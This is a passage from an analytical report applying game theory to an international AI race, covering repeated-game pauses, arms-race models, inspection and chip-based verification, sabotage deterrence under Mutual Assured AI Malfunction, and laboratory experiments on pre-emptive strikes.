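In Balsgaard's equilibrium, however, a state that has raced once can never restore its reputation, so a single breach would end the pause permanently, and presumably a single false report of a breach would too. The proof also shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that states would settle on it.

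Balsgaard uses the model to explain the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were nine in 2015. The model fits this record, but so do the rival explanations the dissertation mentions, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, domestic politics and the psychology of leaders.

### If the first breach is the last

Every result so far depends on the rivals having a next round. *The Manhattan Trap* examines the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A state with such an advantage wouldn't need to fear its rival's response.

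This report's own extension of the first example shows how much this matters. Suppose one of two undeterrable states breaks a pause and gets 12 that round. With some probability the breach settles the contest, and the state keeps getting 12 every round. Otherwise the rival responds and both get 1 from then on. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, breaking the pause is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of settling the contest. But 12 is a low value for lasting dominance. If racing alone is worth 50 a round instead, a 10% chance is enough.

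That chance is presumably small while AI systems are weak, and grows as they approach the level that would bring dominance. A pause could therefore hold for years and then fail when systems get close to that level. If states foresee this, the pause may fail sooner, since a state that expects its rival to break it in a certain year would rather break it the year before. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, cooperation also breaks down only in the final rounds. That does little harm if all rounds matter equally, but in an AI race the final rounds would contain most of the danger and most of the prize.

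Cooperation may be easier to sustain because nobody knows when the race will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge about the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. But if progress in AI made the end date plain to both governments, the last-round problem would return. Conditional states would still avoid this problem if they stayed conditional, but in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a clearer path to superintelligence can turn a conditional state into an undeterrable one.

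Some experts doubt that the AI race has a finish line. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state could not be confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the task is very complex, realistic tests are impossible, and the defender can use decoys or other means of delivery. A perfect defence faces similar obstacles. Even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would survive to respond.

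If Fearon is right, repeated models fit an AI race better than a single-choice model does. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whatever it can really do. If leaders think that the next breakthrough will settle everything, they will behave as they would in the last round of a repeated game.

### Arming until a breakout does not pay

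Every period in Balsgaard's model starts afresh, whereas in reality weapons and knowledge accumulate. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objected that ordinary repeated games leave out both this accumulation and the option to attack. In his model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and otherwise loses. If it wins, it takes over the defender and the game ends.

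The start is the most dangerous position because neither state has any arms, so a state that built one unit while the other built none could conquer the other. Both states therefore build, and they stop at the first level where building one more unit before the other can respond would no longer be enough to win. If each state has *a* units, this requires *a* + 1 < *m* × *a*.

| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Units each state builds before stopping |
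|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |

As m falls towards 1, so that the smallest lead is enough, the race never stops. The race also lasts longer if a state can build more before its rival reacts. If m is 1.5 and a state could add four units unseen, the lowest safe level would rise from three units to nine, by this text's calculation. Better monitoring therefore lets both sides stop earlier. In a richer version of the model, states may fight at once if arming to the stable level would be too expensive.

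This result implies that two states that pause early, when neither has much, may be less secure than two that pause later, when a sprint would gain little. But Fearon's model leaves out any shared risk from the weapons themselves. In an AI race, the systems could become dangerous before they reach the level at which a breakout is no longer worthwhile. That level may not exist if advanced AI speeds up its own development and turns small leads into large ones. Fearon also assumes for most of the paper that each state knows the other's preferences. He considers only strategies that depend on current arms levels, which rules out plans to punish a past breach.

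*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a more recent RAND paper, models the AI race between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides choose to sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the arrival of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes growing shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control.

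Root and Balsgaard thus reach opposite conclusions about repetition. Fearon's model suggests how both could be right about different races. Repetition calms a race if a cheated state can restore the balance in the next round, but may not if a lead gained in one round carries over and grows.

### How inspection changes the payoffs

Inspection gives the cheated state time to respond. In the running example, a conditional state gets 10, 9, 1 and −8 and tolerates a 10% chance that its rival races. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a state that races in secret, early enough for the other to join on equal terms, in which case each gets 1. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

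Inspection changes two payoffs. With inspection, a state that pauses while its rival races expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 instead of −8, so its loss from pausing falls from 9 to 0.9. A state that races while its rival pauses expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 instead of 9, so its gain from keeping to a mutual pause rises from 1 to 8.2.

If A can inspect B but B cannot inspect A, A's loss falls while its gain stays the same, and A's tolerance rises from 10% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or 53%. B's tolerance also rises, to 8.2 ÷ (8.2 + 9), or 48%. B learns nothing about A, but it gives up less by pausing because it can no longer expect to race undetected. If both can inspect, each has a tolerance of 8.2 ÷ (8.2 + 0.9), or 90%.

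| Chance of catching a racing state in time | Tolerance of the only state that inspects | Tolerance of a state that is inspected but cannot inspect | Tolerance of each state if both inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% | 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 75% | 31% | 44% | 76% |
| 90% | 53% | 48% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 99% |

Even weak inspection can change an undeterrable state's behaviour. If inspectors have more than an 18% chance of catching it in time, racing alone is worth less to it than a mutual pause, and the state becomes conditional. The threshold is the same in the repeated game because in both cases the state weighs an extra 2 against the risk of losing 11.

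Inspection can also break the chain of defensive racing. In the earlier example, costs ran evenly from 0 to 90 and every type raced. If inspectors on both sides have a 20% chance of catching a racing state in time, the chain stops at 9% of types. With a 90% chance, it stops at about 0.1%.

False alarms do little damage in a single encounter. With a 90% chance of detection, the tolerance would fall only from 90% to 89% if inspectors wrongly reported a violation one time in ten and both states then raced. But if states renewed the pause every year and a false alarm ended it for good, the pause would probably end within seven years. A lasting pause therefore needs a way to investigate alarms and recover from them.

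### Breakout time

These figures depend mostly on what "in time" means. In arms control, the *breakout time* is how long a state would need to gain a decisive lead after it starts to break the rules. Suppose that inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a secret programme in each month that it runs, and that the rival can respond at once.

| Breakout time | Chance of catching the violation in time | Tolerance if both inspect |
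|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 90% | 90% |
| 12 months | 72% | 73% |
| 6 months | 47% | 50% |
| 2 months | 19% | 26% |
| 1 month | 10% | 18% |

The inspectors are equally good in every row, but at a breakout time of one month they no longer deter the undeterrable state, which would hold back only if it faced at least an 18% chance of being caught. If breakout times shrink as AI approaches a decisive level, an inspection system that protects a pause at first may later fail to protect it, so the parties would have to keep improving the system. Any delay in responding to a discovered violation has the same effect as a shorter breakout time.

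### A model of guarantees built into chips

Inspecting AI development means finding out what computers are doing. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a proposal to attach a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or stop it from doing forbidden work. An appendix covers when states would keep to an agreement that relied on such chips.

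Each of two powers either complies or covertly defects. Compliance by both is worth 1, and winning the race is worth U. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability D. If it doesn't, the first to defect wins with probability w. The first defector therefore expects a payoff of U × (1 − D) × w, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

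Aarne and Petrie suggest that U might be at most 1.5 and D at least 10%. The agreement is then stable if w is below 74%. The quicker the other side detects the defection, the closer w comes to 50%, and they think it plausible that chips of this kind would keep it well below 74%. The result is sensitive to U, as they point out. With a U of 2, the limit on w falls to 56%, unless D is much higher as well. If D is above 1 − 1 ÷ U, which is 33% when U is 1.5, defection never pays. (They print this threshold as 1 ÷ U, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

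Stability in this sense means only that a state would comply if it were sure that its rival would too. If we assume that each side has an even chance of winning when both defect at once, Aarne and Petrie's values imply that a state could tolerate 17% doubt about its rival's compliance if w is 70%, 58% if w is 60%, and 79% if w is 55%. An agreement that only just meets their condition would therefore count as stable but collapse at the slightest doubt.

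They also give both powers the same values. Suppose that a rival thinks winning is worth three times as much as the agreement and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. A race with no head start is then worth 3 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 1.43 times as much to it as the agreement. It therefore prefers a mutual race to mutual compliance, and even instant detection would not deter it. Inspection can deter states that want to race alone, but not a state that prefers racing an equal to complying.

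Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it would be, since most states would rather be conquered than destroyed. They also leave out small or ambiguous breaches.

Their comparison of two kinds of agreement shows that preventing violations can be riskier than detecting them. In the first kind, chips only report what they do. If one side cheats, the other can quickly turn its own unrestricted chips to the forbidden work, which keeps w near 50% but could start a very fast and dangerous race. In the second kind, chips refuse to break the rules. This works until one state finds a way around the controls, perhaps a software flaw that frees all its chips at once. Its rival's chips would still be restricted, so w could be much higher.

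The same formula determines whether a state joins in the first place. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse if U were 1.5 and D were 10%, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it. It would join if it estimated D at 20%, which lowers the value of racing to 0.96, or if the laggard offered it concessions worth more than 0.08.

### Which violations inspectors could catch

How easily inspectors could catch a violation depends partly on how many chips it takes. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state would have to compromise many chips to evade limits on developing AI, but only a few to adapt an existing model or run it in a forbidden way, and perhaps only one to smuggle a powerful model out of the monitored system. A pause on the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than a rule about what states do with models they already have.

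Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors watch the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, this sampling alone would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance rises to 95% for 3,000 chips and falls to about 10% for 100. A state could also avoid the guarded chips by stockpiling older ones or making its own in secret. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to help with this, as they do with nuclear weapons, but accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape control.

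Rivals would also have to trust the devices. A state might suspect that the country that designed the secure processor had built in a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly and justifying every choice, or sending everything through two processors made by rival blocs and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither arrangement exists yet, and a pause agreed in a hurry would have to begin with weaker tools.

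Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about inspection, arguing in the RAND collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are closely entangled and often work in the same way. Checking compliance would mean looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. For a government that fears its rival, the harm from inspection could outweigh the reassurance, as it did for the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example that refused to admit inspectors.

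Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI systems recognisable through verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to lucrative markets. These standards would make it easier to see which systems a rival had built for war. They would do less to verify a pause, because a civilian laboratory could train a dangerously powerful model on ordinary commercial chips.

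## Threats of sabotage or war against a rival who may not yield

A government that finds its rival racing can race too, or it can threaten to stop the rival by sabotage or war. Such a threat works if the rival gives way under pressure, but backfires if the rival presses harder. A small chance that a state is undeterrable has opposite effects in these two cases.

### Fear that leads to racing and fear that leads to yielding

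In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, a state loses c by racing, gains μ from a lead, and loses d by pausing while its rival races. The chain of defensive racing requires d to be larger than μ, which makes the game a stag hunt. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, they also study the case where μ is larger, which makes the game chicken. A state whose c lies between d and μ, which they call an *opportunistic* type, then races against a pausing rival and pauses against a racing one.

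Doubt spreads among opportunistic types too, but with a different result. States that are nearly cautious back down because their rival might be undeterrable, which leads states that are nearly undeterrable to race in the expectation that others will back down.

Examples in this section are this report's own unless a source is named. In this one, two pairs of states have costs spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the stag-hunt pair, μ is 10 and d is 90, while in the chicken pair, μ is 90 and d is 10. In each pair, 10% of types are undeterrable, 10% are cautious, and half of all types race in equilibrium.

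Now suppose a rumour spreads that state A's leaders are fanatics, so that both sides accept a further 20% chance that A will race whatever happens. A is ordinary if the rumour is false.

| | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B races before the rumour | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that B races after the rumour | 66% | 34% |
| Chance that an ordinary A races after the rumour | 63% | 63% |
| Payoff to an ordinary A with a cost of 50 before the rumour | −45 | −5 |
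| Payoff to the same A after the rumour | −46.6 | 9.8 |

In the stag hunt, the rumour frightens B into racing and leaves an ordinary A slightly worse off, but in chicken it frightens B into pausing, and an ordinary A gains a good deal. A government that believes it is playing chicken therefore has a reason to spread the rumour itself. If both governments do so, neither benefits. Ordinary states on both sides then race 45% of the time, and an ordinary A gets −5.6.

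In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) model two states that can each lay an irrevocable claim to disputed territory. If a clash would do great harm, the game is like chicken, because a state that faces a rival's claim would rather concede than fight. If a clash would do little harm and the first mover has a large advantage, the game is like a stag hunt.

They also find that conflict can become more likely when a clash would be more damaging. As the potential damage rises from a low level, each side becomes willing to concede more, which makes a challenge more tempting. Further increases discourage challenges only when the potential damage is already very high. Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently because he was convinced that the United States would not risk a major war by invading. By analogy, a growing fear of AI catastrophe might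 at first encourage a government to race, if it expected the same fear to make its rival back down.

### Provocateurs and pacifists

Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist inside state A who knows A's cost of racing and can only make a public statement. The extremist is either a provocateur, who wants A to race, or a pacifist, who wants A to pause. Both want B to pause, and everybody knows which type he is.

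In a stag hunt, only the provocateur has any influence. He speaks out when A is a conditional state that would otherwise pause but could be frightened into racing. B knows this, so when he speaks, B expects A to race and races too unless it is cautious. A then races because it expects B to. His silence is alarming too, because he also stays quiet when A is so hawkish that it needs no encouragement. With the stag-hunt numbers above, he speaks out 13% of the time, but his presence cuts the chance of a mutual pause from 25% to 5%.

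Every type of both states, even the most hawkish, would be better off without him. They cannot agree to ignore him, because his statements carry information about A. A promise to stay calm would not help much either, since every type would make it, as Aumann pointed out. A leader who does not react may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis.

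The December 2001 attack on India's parliament, by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored, is an example of provocation. Pakistan's president had been trying to suppress militant groups and had sent troops to the Afghan border. When India mobilized, he moved the troops to the Indian border. By the model's logic, the attack was a moderately good sign about Pakistan's leaders, because militants have no need to provoke a government that is already set on conflict. In an AI race, an official who publicly demanded a crash programme might provoke the rival in the same way. If he misjudged his own government, though, he could frighten the rival into racing while his own side continued to pause.

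A pacifist has no influence in a stag hunt. He would send the calming message whatever A's type, so B would learn nothing from it. In chicken, the provocateur has no influence, but the pacifist can make A back down by organising a protest that emboldens B. With the chicken numbers, the chance that A races falls from 50% to 18%, and the chance that B races rises from 50% to 76%. The chance that both race falls from 25% to 13%, but the chance of a mutual pause also falls, from 25% to 20%. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, even if that meant yielding to communism.

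### Weapons that make peace harder to keep

A threat of force can deter an aggressor, but it also makes being caught unprepared more dangerous. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) separates two motives for attack. The *predatory* motive is what a state would gain by attacking a peaceful rival instead of living in lasting peace. The *preemptive* motive is the loss it would avoid by attacking at the same time as an aggressive rival instead of being taken by surprise.

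If both states know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters. More destructive weapons then always help, because they make attacking less attractive. If each state sees the value of peace with some error, however small, as in the global games described earlier, both motives matter. Between equal states, peace then lasts only if a state would lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than by being taken by surprise. In this report's terms, its tolerance must be above 50%.

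Suppose lasting peace is worth 105 to each side:

| Weapons | Surprise attacker | Both attack | Victim of surprise | Tolerance | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 75 | 50 | 25 | 55% | lasts |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | −25 | 39% | fails |
| Extremely destructive | −25 | −50 | −75 | 84% | lasts |

Moderately destructive weapons lower the attacker's payoff a little and the victim's a lot, so each side has more reason to strike first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel think this may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war, while semi-automatic weapons are widely thought to fuel civil wars in Africa.

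They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side gains little by striking first. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. The prospect of outside intervention, even if late, can also help because it makes a surprise attack less harmful to the victim.

Sabotage of AI projects could resemble the medium weapons. If it would cripple an unprepared state but only slow a prepared one, each side would have a reason to strike first. Measures that reduced the harm to the victim, such as a promise by third countries to share computing power, would make striking first less urgent.

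### The value of a reputation for stubbornness

The rumour example shows that an ordinary state can gain by seeming undeterrable. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that even a small doubt about a rival's preferences can be enough. They considered a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market, but there is a small chance that the store prefers to fight.

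Suppose a competitor gains 0.5 if the store tolerates it, loses 0.5 if the store fights, and gets nothing if it stays out. In the last town, an ordinary store has no reputation left to protect and would give in, so the competitor enters unless the chance that the store is a born fighter is above 50%. With two towns left, a chance above 25% keeps the competitor out, and this threshold halves with every additional town. With seven towns left, a 1% chance is enough. If a competitor did enter at that stage, an ordinary store would fight about 64% of the time, because giving in once would reveal its type. At that rate, the competitor would lose on average by entering.

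Rivals can test a government in many small disputes, and its responses build a reputation. But that reputation is worth least when few tests remain, and an AI race might have only one or two decisive tests.

In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied bargaining in which neither side knows whether the other will ever concede. Suppose two states each demand 60% of something worth 100, and each loses 10% a year by waiting for a settlement. A state that concedes gets 40. If it waits another year, it loses 4 but gains an extra 20 if the rival concedes, so it will wait only if the rival has about a 20% chance of conceding each year. The longer a state holds out, the more likely it seems to be a type that never concedes. If each side starts with a 1% chance of being such a type, the dispute can last up to 23 years.

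If A has a 5% chance of being stubborn and B only a 1% chance, B concedes at once 80% of the time. A small difference in reputation therefore largely decides who wins. B's weaker reputation would take longer to grow, and only a high chance of immediate concession can raise the probability that B is stubborn to 5% when it does not concede.

Waiting in an AI race may also bring a risk of catastrophe, as in nuclear *brinkmanship*, where each side tries to make the other back down by raising the risk of a disaster that neither wants. Suppose a state's payoff is 12 if its rival yields, −8 if the state itself yields and −100 in a disaster. The state would accept a risk of up to about 18% if it were sure this would make the rival yield. If it thought the rival was as likely to hold firm as to yield, and planned to yield if the rival held firm, it would accept a risk of only about 10%.

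The political scientist Robert Powell modelled such crises in the late 1980s with each side unsure of the other's resolve. He found that the more resolute state may overestimate its rival's resolve and yield first. A state can therefore win by exaggerating its willingness to face disaster, but if both states do this, they may raise the risk further than they intended. The risk can also weaken the defender. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* finds that the danger of a war turning nuclear by accident may require states to spend either more or less on conventional forces for deterrence.

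### The madman strategy

Richard Nixon took the idea of seeming undeterrable further. His chief of staff H. R. Haldeman recalled that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, a strategy Nixon called his "madman theory". In October 1969 Nixon put American nuclear forces on a secret alert, hoping that Soviet intelligence would notice and that Moscow might then press North Vietnam to settle. The war went on for more than three years after the alert.

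The political scientist Roseanne McManus compared how leaders with and without a reputation for madness fared in international disputes. She found that such a reputation generally made it harder to deter challenges, though a mild one could sometimes help in a crisis. The reputation may not be the cause, since leaders who seem mad may also pick worse fights. Still, the findings fit the theory that a reputation for recklessness frightens some rivals into yielding and others into striking first.

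*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) examines a state whose rival may be greedy or fearful. A greedy rival will attack unless it thinks the state is likely enough to be armed, while a fearful one will attack if it thinks the state is too likely to be armed. Suppose a greedy rival holds back if the chance that the state is armed is at least 30%, and a fearful one holds back if it is below 60%. A state that has a 40% chance of being armed, and keeps secret whether it is, is safe from both. If inspectors revealed the truth, a greedy rival would attack an unarmed state and a fearful rival would attack an armed one. An inspection that calms a rival known to be fearful can therefore be dangerous when the rival's preferences are unknown.

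Their model has a parallel in Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade, and hid the truth both times. He may have hoped to deter enemies by keeping them in doubt. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with the stated purpose of disarming him. If that was the real motive, the doubt made war more likely instead of deterring it.

A reputation for resisting pressure carries less risk than a reputation for aggression. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2017 model, a state that lowers its cost of conflict gains in stag hunts as well as in chicken. It will concede less, so its rival has less to gain from a challenge. An AI developer might do the equivalent by making itself less vulnerable to being overtaken, so that it could pause without fear and would not need to seem mad.

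### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds, by anything from covert interference to a physical attack.

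In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state's bid for AI dominance threatens other states because it will either lose control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate the rest. They believe AI powers are already in a situation resembling Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters such bids, because large AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. To keep this situation stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building AI infrastructure far from cities.

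Governments have considered such action before. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Bertrand Russell, later a founder of the campaign for unilateral disarmament, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise.

The threat of sabotage can work in two ways. It can make the expected harm to a state outweigh the benefits of attempting a project (*deterrence by punishment*), or it can make the project likely to fail (*denial*). A state that cannot be deterred may ignore the threatened punishment, but sabotage could still stop its project.

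A small formula covers both. Let V be what a state gains from a successful project, compared with holding back. Let k be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and x what the state loses if it does, again compared with holding back. Racing is then worth (1 − k) × V − k × x, and the state prefers to hold back if

k > V ÷ (V + x).

In the running example, an undeterrable state gets 12 for racing alone and 10 for a mutual pause, so V is 2. The state is undeterrable only in the sense that its rival's racing does not deter it. If a sabotaged project would leave it 3 worse off than a mutual pause, a 40% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it. If dominance were worth 50 to it, V would be 40, and the chance of sabotage would have to be 93%.

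| Gain from success (V) | Loss if stopped (x) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 40 | 3 | 93% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |

Harsher punishment raises x, which helps when V is moderate but does little when V is very large. Denial does not depend on V, because sabotage that stops 90% of projects does so even if it deters nobody. But a determined state can try again, and if it makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%.

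Denial also affects the state that makes the threat. In the running example, a conditional state gets −8 if it pauses while its rival races. Suppose that it can sabotage the rival's project with an 80% chance of success, which would restore the mutual pause and its payoff of 10. Pausing and relying on sabotage then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−8) = 6.4, compared with 1 for racing too. The conditional state now prefers to pause even against a racing rival, so it has become cautious.

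This ignores the risk of war. If war is worth −30, relying on sabotage beats joining the race only if the chance that sabotage starts a war is below about 15%. Between 15% and 40%, sabotage is still better than letting the rival win. Above 40%, the state would not carry out its threat, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat.

### The case against MAIM

Several critics doubt that the threat would deter anybody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes an objection by Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues that a state which stops its programme loses essentially the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged. In the formula, x is then close to zero, and only nearly certain sabotage would deter. If a state that stops at least saves the money and keeps its rivals' goodwill, x is larger, but it may still be small compared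 with V.

Others say that the scheme has no stable equilibrium. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly destroy the attacker, whereas sabotage may only delay a project, and a state that expects an enormous prize will accept the delay. The formula supports this objection when the prize, V, is very large. But V should reflect the risk that the state's own AI escapes its control, which lowers V for any government that takes the risk seriously. The objection is therefore strongest for a state that doubts the risk.

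States may also misread each other's intentions, or know so little about each other's progress that they sabotage a project that was never close to dominance. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. A government that took this seriously would have to act much earlier, with even less information.

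*Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war, the danger that *Demonstrating Restraint* models, among the catastrophic risks of racing. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that carefully crafted deterrence, along with cooperation, might be an alternative to racing.

### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states fearing a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage or preventive war with or without a doctrine, and that a doctrine can at least make their reactions more predictable. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of the magazine that published the reply, and he directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine.

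They reject most comparisons with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project beforehand, so it doesn't matter whether the target can tell who sabotaged it. A state can fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out. In the terms used above, they are defending denial, though they also count on the threat to deter.

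They also consider a rival determined to pursue superintelligence at all costs, although they do not believe any state would actually do so if it expected the response they describe. The rival's opponents would respond in steps, each showing that they were prepared to go further. Protecting the project against sabotage would use resources that the rival could otherwise put into research. Threats could also focus on especially risky methods, such as fully autonomous AI research, to give the rival a reason to choose safer ones. If it still refused to negotiate or allow transparency, others would have ample confirmation of its intentions.

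How strongly a rival's behaviour suggests that it is undeterrable depends on how often an ordinary state would do the same. Suppose that 5% of rivals are undeterrable and all of these fortify their data centres. If 30% of other states also fortify theirs, for instance to prevent theft, the chance that a fortified rival is undeterrable is only 15%. If instead we look at which states keep refusing all talks and inspection through several rounds of pressure, and all undeterrable rivals but just 2% of other states do so, the chance that a refusing state is undeterrable is 72%. A rival's response to repeated pressure is therefore more informative than a single sign such as fortification. But sabotage may itself make an ordinary government refuse inspection, because it fears that inspectors are looking for targets. The more often that happens, the weaker the evidence from refusal.

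They say that most projections put the time from fully autonomous AI research to superintelligence at months or years. On vague thresholds, they point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly where the line is, and that no rival seems keen to find out. But a research project that might lead to dominance is harder to identify than an attack, so a vague line leaves more room for a mistaken strike.

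Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to cooperation in time, since states that can sabotage each other have a reason to accept inspection and enforceable limits. Inspection would address their critics' concern about poor information, but states would have to keep their threats restrained until inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work.

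### What each side must assume about the other

A state that threatens sabotage has to assume either that its rival will back down or that it can stop the rival's project without starting a war. In chicken, the rival backs down once it believes the threat. In a stag hunt, the threat looks like preparation for an attack, which gives the rival a reason to strike first or hide its work.

Governments may not know whether toughness will make a rival back down or become more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström note that people disagreed about this with regard to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In their model of extremists, a provocateur can still set off a spiral of fear if the chance that the rival will respond by backing down is small, but not if it is large.

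The state under threat has to judge what the saboteur wants. Holding back is safe if the saboteur only wants to prevent dominance, but it helps a saboteur that wants to win. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that superintelligence would be used only for peaceful purposes. Russia would have as little reason to trust an American assurance that sabotage was purely defensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges states to strengthen their economies and armed forces through AI while they deter one another, which makes a defensive saboteur even harder to distinguish from one trying to win.

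## How people, AI models and governments act under such doubt

Governments face decisions like these too rarely for us to learn from their record whether a small chance of a reckless rival leads them to race, yield or stay calm. Laboratory experiments can test part of the question, because a researcher can fix the payoffs, pair strangers at computers and count how many attack out of fear.

### Attacking a stranger who has no reason to attack

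In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each player in a pair 1,500 yen and an on-screen button. If neither pressed it within a minute, both kept their money. If one pressed first, that player lost 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 and could no longer press. Both did best if neither pressed, yet almost half the players did. When only one player in each pair had a working button, 1 out of 26 pressed it.

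The second version comes close to measuring the share of people who can't be deterred, because a player who attacks somebody harmless would presumably attack anybody. That share was 4% in this sample, but with only 26 people the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 20%.

If both players try to press, each has an even chance of being first and earns 950 yen on average, while a player who waits and gets hit earns 500. Waiting therefore loses 450 yen if the other player presses and gains 100 if the other doesn't. By the tolerance formula, waiting is better on average as long as the chance that the other presses is below 100 ÷ 550, or 18%. A 4% chance of meeting a spiteful stranger is too low to justify an attack. But if about half of all players press, attacking earns about 1,175 yen on average and waiting only 1,000, so those who attacked out of fear had judged the others correctly.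 (The calculations from these experiments are this report's own.)

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), 176 students at Hokkaido University played the game with smaller stakes. Each had 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim 500, which raises the tolerance to 33%. Of the students, 19% attacked, and at that rate waiting was better by about 40 yen. About 30% had attacked in a similar version of the 2013 experiment with the original stakes. The formula implies fewer attacks at a higher tolerance, though a comparison between two separate experiments is only suggestive. The researchers had first divided the students into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but students attacked members of the other group no more often than members of their own.

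In the Hokkaido experiment, 30% of the men but only 5% of the women attacked, although they all faced the same payoffs. People evidently differ in how much risk they accept or in what they expect of strangers, and the chain of defensive racing depends on this kind of variation.

### Thirteen rounds with rockets

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a first-strike game in which two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses all earnings so far and most future ones, and can't strike back. Abbink and de Haan found that players didn't strike out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would. In one version this fear led as many as 80% of players to strike, though trust between the players could reduce hostility considerably.

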